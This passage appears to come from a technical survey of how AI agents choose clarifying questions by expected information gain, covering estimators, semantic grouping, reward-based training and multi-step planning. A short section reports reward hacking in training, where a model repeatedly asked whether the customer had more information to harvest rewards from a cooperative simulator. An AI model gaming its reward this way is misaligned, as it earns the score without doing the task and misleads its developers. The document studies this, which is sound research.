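E may still be worth asking. Question D, whether the list is for a newsletter, provides no information because half of users would say yes under every interpretation. Suppose those users answer E with "a newsletter", while the other half give reasons that reveal how they want to match records and which one to keep. One might say, "We're sending a catalogue by courier, and the older records have out-of-date phone numbers." This points to matching by name and address and keeping the newest record, which leaves interpretations 7 and 8. Half of the replies provide no information and the other half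 provide 2 bits, so E's expected information gain is 1 bit, the same as question A's.

### How wording distorts the score

Suppose users type their answers to question A, about how to match records, and each of the two answers has 16 equally likely wordings. The text of the reply then has 5 bits of entropy, 1 for the answer and 4 for the wording. Knowing the interpretation would still leave 4 bits for the wording, so the gain is 1 bit, as before. An agent that scored questions by answer entropy alone would rank this version of A above question C, which has four fixed answers and 2 bits of entropy.

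The subtraction removes the effect of wording only if the agent knows how likely each wording is. Suppose it samples two replies for each of the eight interpretations and treats replies as the same only if their text is identical. It may then find 16 different replies. Their entropy is 4 bits overall and 1 bit within each interpretation, so the score is 3 bits, the maximum for eight interpretations. An irrelevant question would get the same score if its replies were all worded differently.

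*Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?* (2025) uses a shortcut to estimate how much a question would reveal about a student's knowledge. It compares the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities before and after the first token of the correct answer, on the grounds that most of the uncertainty disappears at the start of an answer. This would work poorly for question E, because the answers "For a newsletter" and "For a courier delivery" begin with the same word.

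### Offering fixed answers

The simplest solution is to make the open question multiple-choice. In the film experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, the agent treats a question and its five options as a single candidate, so the same question with different options gets a different score. It compares eight candidates per turn. With only five possible answers, the agent can calculate the score exactly, and the gain can't exceed log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

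This format loses anything the user would have volunteered. If question E had "a courier delivery" as an option, the user with the catalogue would choose it and never mention the phone numbers. If the options revealed only how to match records, E's gain would fall from 1 bit to 0.5. If the only options were "newsletter" and "something else", E would be the same as question D and its gain would be zero.

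*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much open-ended questions help when a cooperative language model answers them. Llama-3.3-70B had up to 50 questions to identify a hidden physical object, and a copy of the model answered. The guesser succeeded in 32.1% of games when limited to yes/no questions and 39.4% when it could ask any kind, though only 5.9% of the questions it then asked were open-ended. When the experimenters required open-ended questions, its success rate rose to 97.4%.

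Questions such as "What is the object?" were banned, but a copy of the model that knows the object can still reveal a lot when asked to describe it. Someone cleaning a customer list may have much less to say, so the advantage of open questions is probably smaller in practice.

### Grouping replies by meaning

Another solution lets users answer freely and treats replies with the same meaning as one answer. It adapts semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 to measure how unsure a language model is about its own answers. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes its three stages as generating answers, grouping them by meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups. A clarifying agent could apply it to simulated replies:

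1. The agent samples several replies to the question under each interpretation.
2. It pools the replies and sorts them into groups. A reply joins a group if it implies a reply already there and that reply implies it in return. Otherwise, it starts a new group.
3. It estimates the probability of each group, both overall and under each interpretation.
4. It calculates the entropy of the groups overall and subtracts the average entropy under each interpretation.

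Step 2 usually uses a smaller language model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, to make the comparisons. For step 3, the original method adds up the probabilities the generating model assigns to the replies in each group. According to *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), a variant from Farquhar and colleagues (2024) counts the replies in each group instead, so it also works with models whose probabilities aren't available.

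The groups have to be the same for every interpretation, or the two entropies in step 4 would be computed over different sets of answers. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) keeps them the same by pooling the final answers a model produces after different clarifications and grouping them once. *CLAIM* also groups final answers, whereas the agent here groups the user's possible replies to a clarifying question.

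The score depends heavily on how finely the agent divides the replies. The table shows this for question E, whose true gain is 1 bit.

| How the agent groups the replies | Score for question E (bits) |
|---|---|
| Newsletter, or anything else | 0 |
| Newsletter, with other replies grouped by how to match records | 0.5 |
| Newsletter, with other replies grouped by how to match and which record to keep | 1 |
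| Every sampled reply in its own group | 3 |

Coarse groups discard information, so they can lower a question's score but never raise it if the probabilities are accurate. Fine groups are harmless if the agent has enough samples to estimate their probabilities, but with only a few replies per interpretation, differences in wording look like information. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) proves that its entropy estimate approaches the true value if the number of groups grows more slowly than the square root of the number of texts. This suggests that a question with varied replies needs many more samples than one with a few common answers, though it doesn't give a minimum sample size.

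Replies that settle several choices are hard to sort into groups. "We're sending a catalogue by courier" follows from the longer reply about phone numbers, but the longer reply doesn't follow from it. The two therefore go into separate groups and are treated as no more alike than "newsletter" and "tax audit", even though both point to matching by name and address. Kernel language entropy, a later method, uses degrees of similarity instead of groups, so two replies can count as partly the same.

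Automatic grouping is fairly accurate but far from perfect. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), groups based on two-way implication agreed with a human annotator's on roughly 80 to 84% of pairs of answers. Groups based on embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, did about as well. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also reports that replacing implication checks with embeddings does not substantially worsen uncertainty estimates. Embeddings could save time because the agent would process each reply once instead of running an implication check against every group.

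*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which a language model grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. The most common error was putting wordy refusals that meant the same thing into separate groups. A clarifying agent could make the same error with replies such as "I'm not sure, whatever you think is best", which would raise the scores of questions that users can't answer.

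### Comparing the probability of a reply across interpretations

The agent can avoid grouping by checking how likely the same text would be under other interpretations. It picks an interpretation at random from its belief, simulates a reply, and calculates the probability of that exact reply under the chosen interpretation and several others. It repeats this for many replies and averages the results:

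> estimated gain = average of log₂ (probability of the reply under the interpretation that produced it ÷ average probability of the reply under the comparison interpretations)

Suppose two interpretations are equally likely, and a reply simulated from the first has a probability of 0.08 under the first and 0.01 under the second. Its average probability is 0.045, so it contributes log₂ (0.08/0.045), or 0.83 bits. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, because the reply raises the probability of the first interpretation from 0.5 to 0.889, and log₂ (0.889/0.5) is also 0.83. If the same reply had been simulated from the second interpretation, it would contribute log₂ (0.01/0.045), or −2.17 bits. Individual replies can therefore make negative contributions, although a question's true expected gain is never negative.

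Varied wording does no harm because a reply's contribution depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two interpretations. If an unusual phrasing made the reply a thousand times less likely under both, it would still contribute 0.83 bits.

Statisticians call this a nested Monte Carlo estimator because it calculates an average over interpretations inside an average over replies. If the agent has only 15 interpretations, it can include all of them in the inner average, weighted by its belief, and the only sampling error comes from the choice of replies. When the belief covers many more interpretations than the agent can check, it has to sample them for the inner average. If it draws a new sample for each reply, the estimate is too high on average. The sample sometimes misses the interpretations that would make the reply likely, which makes the inner average too small, and the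 logarithm magnifies underestimates more than overestimates.

In 2020, Foster and colleagues proposed a contrastive version whose inner average always includes the interpretation that produced the reply. Its estimate is too low on average, so the true gain lies between the two versions' average estimates. The table shows these averages for question A when one user in ten answers wrongly, which makes the true gain 0.53 bits.

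| Other interpretations drawn for each reply | Nested estimate | Contrastive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The contrastive estimate also has a ceiling. The interpretation that produced the reply is part of the inner average, so the ratio can't exceed the number of interpretations compared. With 15, including that one, the estimate can't exceed log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits. Two questions with true gains of 5 and 8 bits would both be held to that limit, and the agent might be unable to tell which was better. For the customer list, the ceiling doesn't matter, because the eight interpretations have only 3 bits of entropy.

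More samples can't correct a language model's poor probabilities. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* warns that typos and text length often affect these probabilities, though they have nothing to do with meaning. An effect that is equally strong under every interpretation cancels out in the ratio, but others don't. For example, a model may give a higher probability to a reply that repeats words from the interpretation in its prompt. "Merge duplicates by email" would then seem to favour interpretations that contain the word "merge", even if the user used it loosely and only meant to answer the question about email.

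### Having a model judge each reply

A language model can instead read each simulated reply and decide which interpretations are still possible. If all eight were equally likely at first, a reply that leaves two possible provides log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 2 bits of information. The agent averages this information gain over the replies. For question E, "a newsletter" leaves all eight and the more detailed reasons leave two each, which gives the correct score of 1 bit.

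The judge might infer too much from a reply. Because newsletters usually go out by email, it might treat "a newsletter" as meaning that the user wants to match by email. That would raise E's score from 1 bit to 1.5. Worse, when a real user gave this reply, the agent would rule out interpretations 5 to 8, although half of newsletter users want one of them. Each simulated reply comes from a known interpretation, so the agent can partly guard against this error by checking how often the judge rules that interpretation out. If this happens often, either the judge is too strict or the simulated replies are unrealistic.

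The judge can also score how strongly the conversation supports each interpretation. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, a language model rates how consistent each interpretation is with the conversation, and the agent uses these scores to weight its belief. The scores replace the model's probabilities for the text, which are sensitive to typos and length.

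The agent could also use the answer-first order of simulation. This did badly in the 20 Questions test, but Choudhury and colleagues say it may be preferable when the interpretations are simple and the replies are free-form. The agent samples several replies and gets the model's probabilities for the interpretations after each one. The score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the separate sets of probabilities. Suppose the agent is unsure only whether to match records by email, and the model gives email a probability of 0.9 after one sampled reply and 0.3 after another. The averaged probability of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.971 bits, the entropies after the two replies average 0.675 bits, and the score is the difference, 0.296 bits.

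Hutson and colleagues tried two ways of measuring, after a free-form answer had arrived, how much it had revealed. In one, a language model reads the answer and rates concepts such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance" between −1 and 1. These ratings update a set of weights, and the information gain measures how far the weights have moved. In the other, an algorithm matches the answer to properties in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and removes objects that have none of the matching properties. Questions that scored higher tended to come from shorter games. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with a 43% shorter expected game length for the first measure and 19% for the second.

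Neither formula would transfer well to choosing clarifying questions. The first compares each concept's new weight with its old one, and gives a concept that has just appeared an old weight of one in a trillion. A new concept that ends up with 30% of the weight therefore adds about 11 bits, so an answer's score depends largely on whether it introduces new concepts. The second formula keeps every object that matches at least one of the properties mentioned. For the reply about the courier and the phone numbers, it would keep every interpretation that either matches by name and address or keeps the newest record. That leaves six interpretations instead of two, so a reply that settles two choices would gain 0.415 bits, less than the 1 bit from a reply that settles one.

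The table compares the work needed to score one question against 15 interpretations.

| Method | Simulated replies | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | None | 15 calls for the probabilities of the options |
| Grouping, five replies per interpretation | 75 | Comparing each reply with the existing groups |
| Reply probabilities, one reply per interpretation | 15 | 225 probabilities |
| Model as judge, one reply per interpretation | 15 | 15 judgments of the whole list |

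One reply per interpretation gives only a rough score. For question E, each reply provides either 0 or 2 bits, so the average of 15 independent replies has a standard error of 0.26 bits. The agent could tell a useful question from a useless one, but could not reliably rank two good ones.

*On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring the views a respondent might hold instead of the questions. A language model rates how useful it would be to ask about each view. The simulation then assumes that the agent asks a suitable question and records only whether the respondent holds the view. This tests whether an agent can choose a good subject, but not whether it can word a question clearly or learn from a reply in the respondent's own words.

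### Asking an open question or showing the interpretations

The agent can show the user its interpretations instead of asking an open question. Saparina and Lapata compared the two approaches in their clarification experiment. In the first, Qwen3-4B wrote an open question and then an answer for each reply that a larger model simulated. The alternative was to show the interpretations directly, each with its answer. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the answers included every valid one. "Trained" refers to the version of Qwen3-4B trained to list interpretations.

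| Format | Interpretations from | Passages | Database requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown directly | Trained model | 61.0 | 74.1 |
| Open question, trained model also writes the question and answers | Trained model | 55.3 | 63.4 |
| Open question | Trained model | 52.9 | 59.5 |
| Shown directly | Untrained model | 45.5 | 3.8 |
| Open question | Untrained model | 41.5 | 6.1 |
| Open question | None | 36.6 | 8.4 |

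Showing the trained model's interpretations worked better than the best open-ended version, but only by 7 of 123 questions about passages and 14 of 131 database requests. The quality of the interpretations mattered much more than the format. For database requests, the untrained model did slightly better with an open question than when it showed its own interpretations, but it did very poorly both ways.

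Saparina and Lapata found three common reasons for failure in the open-ended version. Some questions were about the wrong ambiguity or didn't resolve the right one, the simulated users missed plausible replies, and different replies sometimes led to the same final answer. None of the models had been trained to write clarifying questions, and none scored several candidates before asking one. An agent that used expected information gain might have avoided some of these failures.

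The design also favoured showing the interpretations. It counted a list as successful if it contained all the valid answers, which assumes that users would recognise the one they wanted. This can be difficult with database queries, although the written interpretations help. The main advantage of an open question is that a user can mention something the model hadn't considered. The test gave little room for this, because the simulator's prompt included any interpretations the first model had produced and required replies that covered them all.

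Answering an open question can also require knowledge the user doesn't have. In one example, a user reading about the history of Silesia asks "What other state ruled it?" To get the answer "the Holy Roman Empire", the user would have to specify the 14th century. Someone who hasn't read the passage may not know to do that, and would find it easier to choose from a list.

Saparina and Lapata did not test either format with people, and they describe users' preferences as unresolved. The closest evidence from people is Handa and colleagues' study of news preferences, where GPT-4 made better predictions from answers to its own open-ended questions than from comparisons. But those people were describing their tastes, which is easier than specifying how to merge database fields. In Zhou and colleagues' study, real customers also gave short replies far more often than simulated ones, so tests with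 simulated users probably overestimate how much an open-ended question would reveal.

Saparina and Lapata suggest showing the interpretations as options and letting users type a reply if none of them fits. The agent could calculate the part of the score for the listed options exactly and use a judge for typed replies. For the customer list, it might ask "What do you need the list for?" and offer "a newsletter", "a postal mailing" and "phone calls" above a text box.

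## Proposing candidate questions and training models to ask better ones

The score can only rank questions the agent has already proposed. Suppose every candidate question about the customer list described one complete procedure, as question B does (match by email, keep the oldest record, merge the fields). The best of them would gain 0.544 bits. Adding question A, which asks whether to match by email or by name and address, would raise the best gain to 1 bit.

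### Where the candidates come from

Choudhury and colleagues describe two ways to get candidate questions from a language model. The first is to give the model only the conversation and ask for useful questions. The second is to include the current set of interpretations as well and ask for questions that split the set into roughly equal parts. Given only the customer request, a model might well suggest the uninformative question D, whether the list is for a newsletter. With the eight interpretations in the prompt, it can easily find the three choices that separate them, each of which divides the set in half.

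The second approach can go wrong when the set is a small sample. Suppose the agent has found only interpretations 1, 2, 7 and 8. The first two match by email and keep the oldest record, while the other two match by name and address and keep the newest. A model told to divide this set might propose "Do you want me to match by email and keep the oldest record?" The question splits the four evenly and scores 1 bit, as question A does, but it splits all eight interpretations 2 to 6 and so gains only 0.811 bits. A "no" would also mislead the agent. It would be left with interpretations 7 and 8 and conclude that the user wants to match by name and address, even though two of the six interpretations consistent with a "no" match by email.

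Choudhury and colleagues report that showing the model the set works well in 20 Questions, where the targets are distinct, but less well for film tastes, where the profiles overlap.

Kobalczyk and colleagues score five candidates per turn, while Choudhury and colleagues score 15 in 20 Questions and eight in the film task. If one in five of the model's suggestions were close to an even split, five independent suggestions would include at least one such question 67% of the time, eight would include one 83% of the time, and fifteen 96%. Each additional candidate requires one more simulated answer per interpretation. Choudhury and colleagues ask for all the candidates at once, as they do with interpretations, to get more variety.

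A longer list also makes it more likely that a poor question will score well by chance. A question that singles out one user in ten rarely looks balanced on a random sample of ten interpretations, but among 15 unrelated questions like this, at least one would look balanced about 66% of the time. This does little harm if the list also includes a question that really is balanced, since that question will usually score about as high.

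### Letting the model choose

An agent could avoid simulating answers by asking the model which candidate question is best. In the 20 Questions test, this worked worse than explicit scoring. Choudhury and colleagues also tested a version without candidates, in which the model wrote down what it knew and what would help most, then asked a question. The table shows the percentage of targets GPT-4o identified, with standard errors of up to 5 points.

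| How GPT-4o chose its question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit scoring of the candidates | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| Its own choice among the candidates | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Reasoning first, no candidates | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Direct prompting | 45 | 45 | 34 |

Explicit scoring beat the model's own choice by 16 to 55 points in all 18 combinations of model and target set. The model's own choice averaged 39% across these combinations, compared with 30% for direct prompting. Prompting the model to reason first averaged almost the same as having it choose among candidates, so a list of candidates is of limited use to a model that can't rank them. The model would have to work out how each of the 15 questions divides the interpretations to rank them properly.

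Reasoning before asking a question doesn't always help. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. Its success rate fell in all four categories they tried when it reasoned before each question.

### From scores to preference pairs

Developers can instead score questions during training and teach the model to write high-scoring ones directly. Researchers call this amortisation, because developers do the scoring once rather than repeating it in every later conversation.

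In an early example, *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) built a fixed dataset of question pairs, ranking the two questions in each pair by expected information gain. They trained a model on it with direct preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to write the preferred question in each pair and less likely to write the other. For the customer list, one pair might rank question A above question B. According to Choudhury and colleagues, the information gain scores assumed a fixed answer for each target, so they were in effect split scores.

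*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* credits this work with showing that expected information gain is an effective training signal, but identifies two limits. The work tested the trained model only on other categories of 20 Questions, and its dataset stayed fixed as the model's questions changed. Once a model has stopped asking questions like B, it learns little from a pair that marks B as the worse question, and the dataset may contain no examples of the model's new mistakes.

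Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem by scoring the model's latest questions throughout training. In the systems below, the model makes a group of attempts from the same point in a conversation, and training favours attempts with above-average rewards for that group. The systems differ mainly in how they calculate the reward.

### Rewards that don't use the true intent

The information reward in ASIG, the system in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design*, is a question's expected information gain, from 0 to 1 bit. The model being trained estimates this gain from its own beliefs, as Choudhury and colleagues' agent does during a game. The reward covers only the current question, although the method allows for more turns.

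A second reward covers the current question and the next two, giving 5 points for a correct guess and −1 for anything else. This reward does depend on the hidden target. The model rarely made specific guesses at first, so the researchers used only this reward for the first half of training, then added the information reward.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 1,000 targets from 20 categories, such as fruit, rivers and television programmes. They then tested the models on 100 animals and 100 plants, two categories left out of training. The smaller model more than doubled its success rate, but the larger one improved by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Compared with the same models using Choudhury and colleagues' method during the game, the trained models did better in two of the four combinations of model and category and were 25 to 36 times faster.

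It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from better questions. The smaller model also learned to guess specific targets earlier, which the second reward directly encourages. Kriz and colleagues trained Gemma 4 with a version of ASIG that used only the information reward, and without reasoning, the trained model did no better than the untrained one. This suggests that rewarding correct guesses accounts for a good part of ASIG's success, though it isn't conclusive because they used a different model and different data.

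Training a model on its own beliefs about what users want can also work poorly, because those beliefs may be wrong. If the model is 99% sure that users want to match customers by email, training does little to reward asking question A, even if half of users want to match by name and address.

Kriz and colleagues avoid this by taking the beliefs from outside the model. They fixed a list of 200 animals, treated them as equally likely at the start of a game, and had GPT-5 estimate the probability of "yes", "no" and "maybe" for each animal and question. The reward is the expected information gain over this list, so it doesn't depend on which animal is the target. They took 1,200 starting positions from 250 games played by GPT-5. The model being trained reasons before it asks, and the reward applies to both the reasoning and the question.

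Gemma 4 was trained only on animals but also improved on plants, celebrities and countries. In all four categories, it succeeded more often than both the untrained model and a version trained to ask without reasoning. The test animals had not been targets in training, but they were on the list of 200, so the other three categories are a stricter test. A game took 39 seconds, compared with 40 minutes when the untrained model scored its questions during play.

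The quality of the list used in training matters a great deal. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model on a list of 100 mammals, the question "Is it a mammal?" scored almost nothing, because the answer was the same for every animal on the list. On other animals, this model did worse than the untrained one. Even on mammals, it did worse than a model trained on 100 animals of all kinds, possibly because the mixed list taught that model to ask about a wider range of features.

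Both studies also give reason to doubt that scoring during the game works reliably. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, scoring did substantially worse on animals than letting the model ask freely. With Gemma 4, it did worse in some categories than the untrained model without reasoning. Choudhury and colleagues never saw performance fall, and their method raised Llama-3.1-8B from 8% to 63% on animals, so model size alone doesn't explain the worse results. Differences in prompts or implementation may be responsible.

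### Rewards that need the true intent

If the developers know what each simulated user wants, they can reward a question by how much the reply raises the probability the model gives to that intent. Suppose again that a model is 99% sure the user wants to match by email, but the user wants to match by name and address. A clear reply to question A raises the probability of the user's true intent from 0.01 to 1, a gain of 6.64 bits. This reward therefore teaches the model to ask A, whereas a reward based on the model's own belief would not.

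The disadvantage is that the reward depends on which user happens to come up. Question B, for example, gets a high reward from the one user in eight who says "yes" and a very low one from the others, so training needs many users to find its average value. Kriz and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward using their animal list. In three of the four categories (all but celebrities), averaging over all the animals and answers gave better results than using the one real target.

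*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to decide when a customer-service agent should ask a question and to write that question. The agent is not changed. The training data are 2,676 decision points from retail tasks in τ-bench, each with a written description of what the customer wants. The reward is how much the average log-probability of the words in that description rises after the customer's reply, or zero if the model doesn't ask a question.

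In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of trainers and pay with a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange scores −0.05 because the reply adds nothing new, while asking how they want to pay scores 0.65 because the reply includes the gift card number. A pointless question can therefore score lower than asking nothing. The trained model asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training.

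The researchers tested the trained model with five agents on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. They report that it raised average success by 3.7 percentage points, from 23.6% to 27.3%, and added 0.3 steps per task. But the results for the individual agents average 27.0%, not 27.3%, which makes the increase 3.4 points. Most of the increase came from the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 points, or fewer than three more tasks per agent.

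The comparison with untrained models is mixed. An untrained Qwen3-8B, which is larger than the trained model, slightly lowered average success when it wrote the questions. But with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, its questions raised success from 33.3% to 39.6%, almost the same as the trained model's 39.7%. Missing information was only a small part of the difficulty. The weakest Qwen agent completed 15.4% of tasks without clarification, 17.8% when the trained model asked questions, and 18.0% when the customer gave every detail at the start.

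### Learning when to ask as well as what to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes a system called CIGAsk that also learns to recognise ambiguous requests. Its main dataset, PACIFIC, contains questions about financial tables and text, and 16% of the questions are ambiguous. For example, a user may ask for an amount without saying which of the two years in a table they mean. Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained on about 15,000 of these questions, with GPT-4o playing the user.

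The reward has three parts:

- The final answer earns up to 1 point, depending on how much its words overlap with the correct answer.
- Each clarifying question earns a reward based on how much the user's reply raises the log-probability of the correct answer. A frozen copy of the model calculates this probability with and without the reply.
- The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question. It loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one, or for asking about a clear one.

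The second part requires the correct answer, and the third requires a label marking each question as ambiguous or clear. The simulated user also needs the question's intended meaning. The table shows the larger model's results when Li and colleagues changed the reward. The answer score measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward during training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
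|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| No information reward | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| No ambiguity reward | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

After training on examples of good conversations but before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.581 and never asked a question. The ambiguity reward mostly determined how often the model asked, while the information reward improved its answers after asking. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could change in another run.

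The full version still asks many unnecessary clarifying questions. It seeks clarification on about 26% of clear questions, which are so common in PACIFIC that these requests make up about three in five of all its clarifying questions. The same training worked better on this measure with Gemma 2, which sought clarification on about 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774.

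### Questions that exploit the reward

A model in training can earn the reward without learning to ask useful questions. In early runs of the customer-service system, the model kept asking whether the customer had any more information. The simulated customer was cooperative and responded by revealing the next part of the goal, so the question earned a high reward every time.

The researchers then trained with a stricter simulator, which answers such questions with "No, that's all" and gives details only when the question is specific. Li and colleagues gave their simulated user a similar rule and also forbade it to mention numbers, since a reply containing the answer would earn the reward without clarifying anything.

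Training with strict simulators may lead models to avoid open questions altogether. Question E, "What do you need the list for?", gains 1 bit if some users volunteer details about the mailing, but it would gain nothing with a simulator that never elaborates. How far a model should rely on open questions depends on how real users respond to them, which a rule in a simulator's prompt can't establish.

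CIGAsk also had problems that counting clarifying questions would miss. Sometimes the model wrote a question and then answered it itself, or restated the user's question without asking anything. Removing the ambiguity reward roughly doubled the share of these failures.

Calculating the reward with the model being trained can also hurt performance. When Li and colleagues used that model instead of the frozen copy, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, lower than with no information reward (0.744). They attribute the fall to the reward shifting as the model changes. However, the customer-service study also calculates its reward with the model being trained, and it reports steady progress. It may matter that this study scores a description of the customer's goal while CIGAsk scores a short answer, but neither study tests this.

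Asking another language model to judge the questions is no safer. In the customer-service experiment, a model trained on a judge's ratings matched the one trained on the information reward on shop tasks, at 18.3%. On airline tasks it reached only 8.0%, compared with 17.3% for the model trained on the information reward and 14.3% with no clarification.

### Transfer to new tasks and users

The airline result for the customer-service system tests transfer, because the model trained only on shop tasks and the airline tasks use different tools. The model also worked with agents that were not part of its training.

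Two of the other studies used MediQ, a benchmark in which a model playing a doctor questions a simulated patient before answering a multiple-choice question. ASIG's training, which used only 20 Questions, transferred slightly at best. The smaller model improved from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the larger one from 54.1% to 54.2%. The smaller model committed to wrong answers less often, but the larger one did so slightly more often.

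Kriz and colleagues report larger gains, but they trained a separate model for this test on games of 20 Questions about diseases. After five questions from the trained model, GPT-5 chose the right diagnosis in 94.7% of 95 skin cases, compared with 90.5% after questions from the untrained model. In 92 cases from specialties that the training games didn't cover, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.2%. These gains amount to only four and five cases, so they could be due to chance.

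Li and colleagues say that CIGAsk transfers to two other sets of questions, but they retrained the model for these, using the same settings. This shows that the training method works on other data, but not that a trained model can handle an unfamiliar task. They also gave the PACIFIC-trained model general-knowledge questions from two further datasets. It answered about as well as the original model when it had to answer directly, and asked for clarification on 6 to 9% of questions when it had the choice. They give examples of sensible clarifying questions, but don't report whether asking improved the answers.

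All four groups tested their trained models with simulated users only. CIGAsk's results depended on which model played the user. With Qwen2.5-7B in place of GPT-4o, the answer score hardly changed (0.783). With the 3-billion-parameter version, it fell to 0.677, and the trained model asked for clarification on only 46% of ambiguous questions. Li and colleagues checked eight of the smaller simulator's replies, and only one matched what the user was supposed to want. Real users who misunderstand a question could weaken the training in the same way. Real users also don't supply a written description of their intent, so developers training on real conversations would have to infer it, for example from the result the user finally accepted.

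## Planning several questions ahead

Every score so far applies to a single question. The agent asks the candidate expected to reduce its uncertainty most immediately, which is called greedy selection. A greedy agent ignores how useful its next questions will be after the answer, so it can learn less than it would by planning ahead if the user will answer only a few questions.

### A high-scoring question in the wrong place

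Suppose the agent with the customer list has four candidate questions. Three of them settle one choice each: question A (how to match records) and the two halves of question C (which record to keep, and whether to merge or delete the other fields). The fourth describes two complete procedures:

- F: "Should I match by email, keep the oldest record and merge the fields, or match by name and address, keep the newest and delete them, or do something else?"

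Question F names interpretations 1 and 8. Each has a probability of 1/8, and "something else" has a probability of 6/8, so the answer has 1.061 bits of entropy. Each of the other three questions would give the agent 1 bit, so a greedy agent asks F.

Six users in eight will reply "something else", which leaves interpretations 2 to 7. Question A splits these into two groups of three and gains 1 bit, but the agent needs it in only three quarters of conversations, so it adds 0.75 bits on average. The next question splits the remaining three into groups of two and one, which adds 0.689 bits on average. If the agent starts with A instead, each of the three single-choice questions gains 1 bit.

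| Questions asked | Total gain starting with F (bits) | Total gain starting with A (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.061 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.811 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

An agent that must act after three questions gets every request right if it starts with A, but only 75% right, counting lucky guesses, if it starts with F. Without a limit, both orders take three questions on average, because F sometimes ends the conversation immediately. The order therefore matters most when the agent can ask only a few questions. Looking two questions ahead is enough to find the better start here, since the agent would compare 2 bits for A with 1.811 bits for F.

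*A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) describes this trade-off for measurements in general, in which a modest gain early on can make larger gains possible later. In the extreme case, the right first question gains nothing by itself. Suppose the spreadsheet has no dates, and the agent doesn't know whether the user adds new records at the top or the bottom. It could ask "Do you add new records at the top?" and "Should I keep the top record in each group?" If both habits are equally common, neither answer alone shows whether the user wants the oldest or newest record, but the two together do. A greedy agent scores each question at zero, while an agent that looks two questions ahead scores the pair at 1 bit.

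Sengupta (2026) argues in *Depth or Description?* that the agent can often solve this problem by changing what it is uncertain about. If each possibility on its list also includes where the user adds new records, the list has four possibilities instead of two. Each question then halves the list and gains 1 bit, so a greedy agent asks both. But adding the wrong details does harm. If the list also included whether the user was writing a newsletter, the useless question D would gain 1 bit too. Sengupta proves that in one family of problems, an irrelevant detail reduces the one-step agent's result to zero, while exact lookahead does as well as before.

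### When greedy questioning is nearly optimal

Researchers studied greedy questioning long before language models, mostly under the name generalised binary search. Its rule is to ask the yes/no question that divides the remaining probability most evenly. When the weights are equal and the answers are certain, this is the same as choosing the question with the highest split score.

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, prove that generalised binary search can't be arbitrarily worse than the best possible plan. If the least likely interpretation has probability p, then:

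> expected number of questions ≤ the best plan's expected number × (ln(1/p) + 1)²

For eight equally likely interpretations, the multiplier is about 9.5. The best plan needs three yes/no questions, so the greedy agent is guaranteed only to need at most about 28, though in practice it would need three. Earlier proofs give tighter bounds that grow with the logarithm rather than its square, but Golovin and Krause consider their own argument easier to extend to other problems.

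The argument relies on diminishing returns. Asking which record to keep rules out four of the eight interpretations at the start, but only two once the user has answered question A. When a question's expected value can only fall as answers come in, a greedy agent loses little by leaving a question until later. The general theorem for a fixed number of steps implies that, when the interpretations are equally likely, greedy questioning rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best plan would.

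These guarantees apply to the probability ruled out, which is a slightly different measure from entropy. The two measures rank yes/no questions the same way but can disagree when questions have more answers. Question A rules out 50% of the probability on average and F only 41%, so an agent choosing by probability ruled out would start with A and avoid the mistake in the example.

The guarantees also assume that the list of interpretations is finite and includes the right one, that the starting probabilities are known, and that the answers contain no errors. They compare the greedy agent with the best plan that uses the same questions, so they don't help if the language model never proposes a good question.

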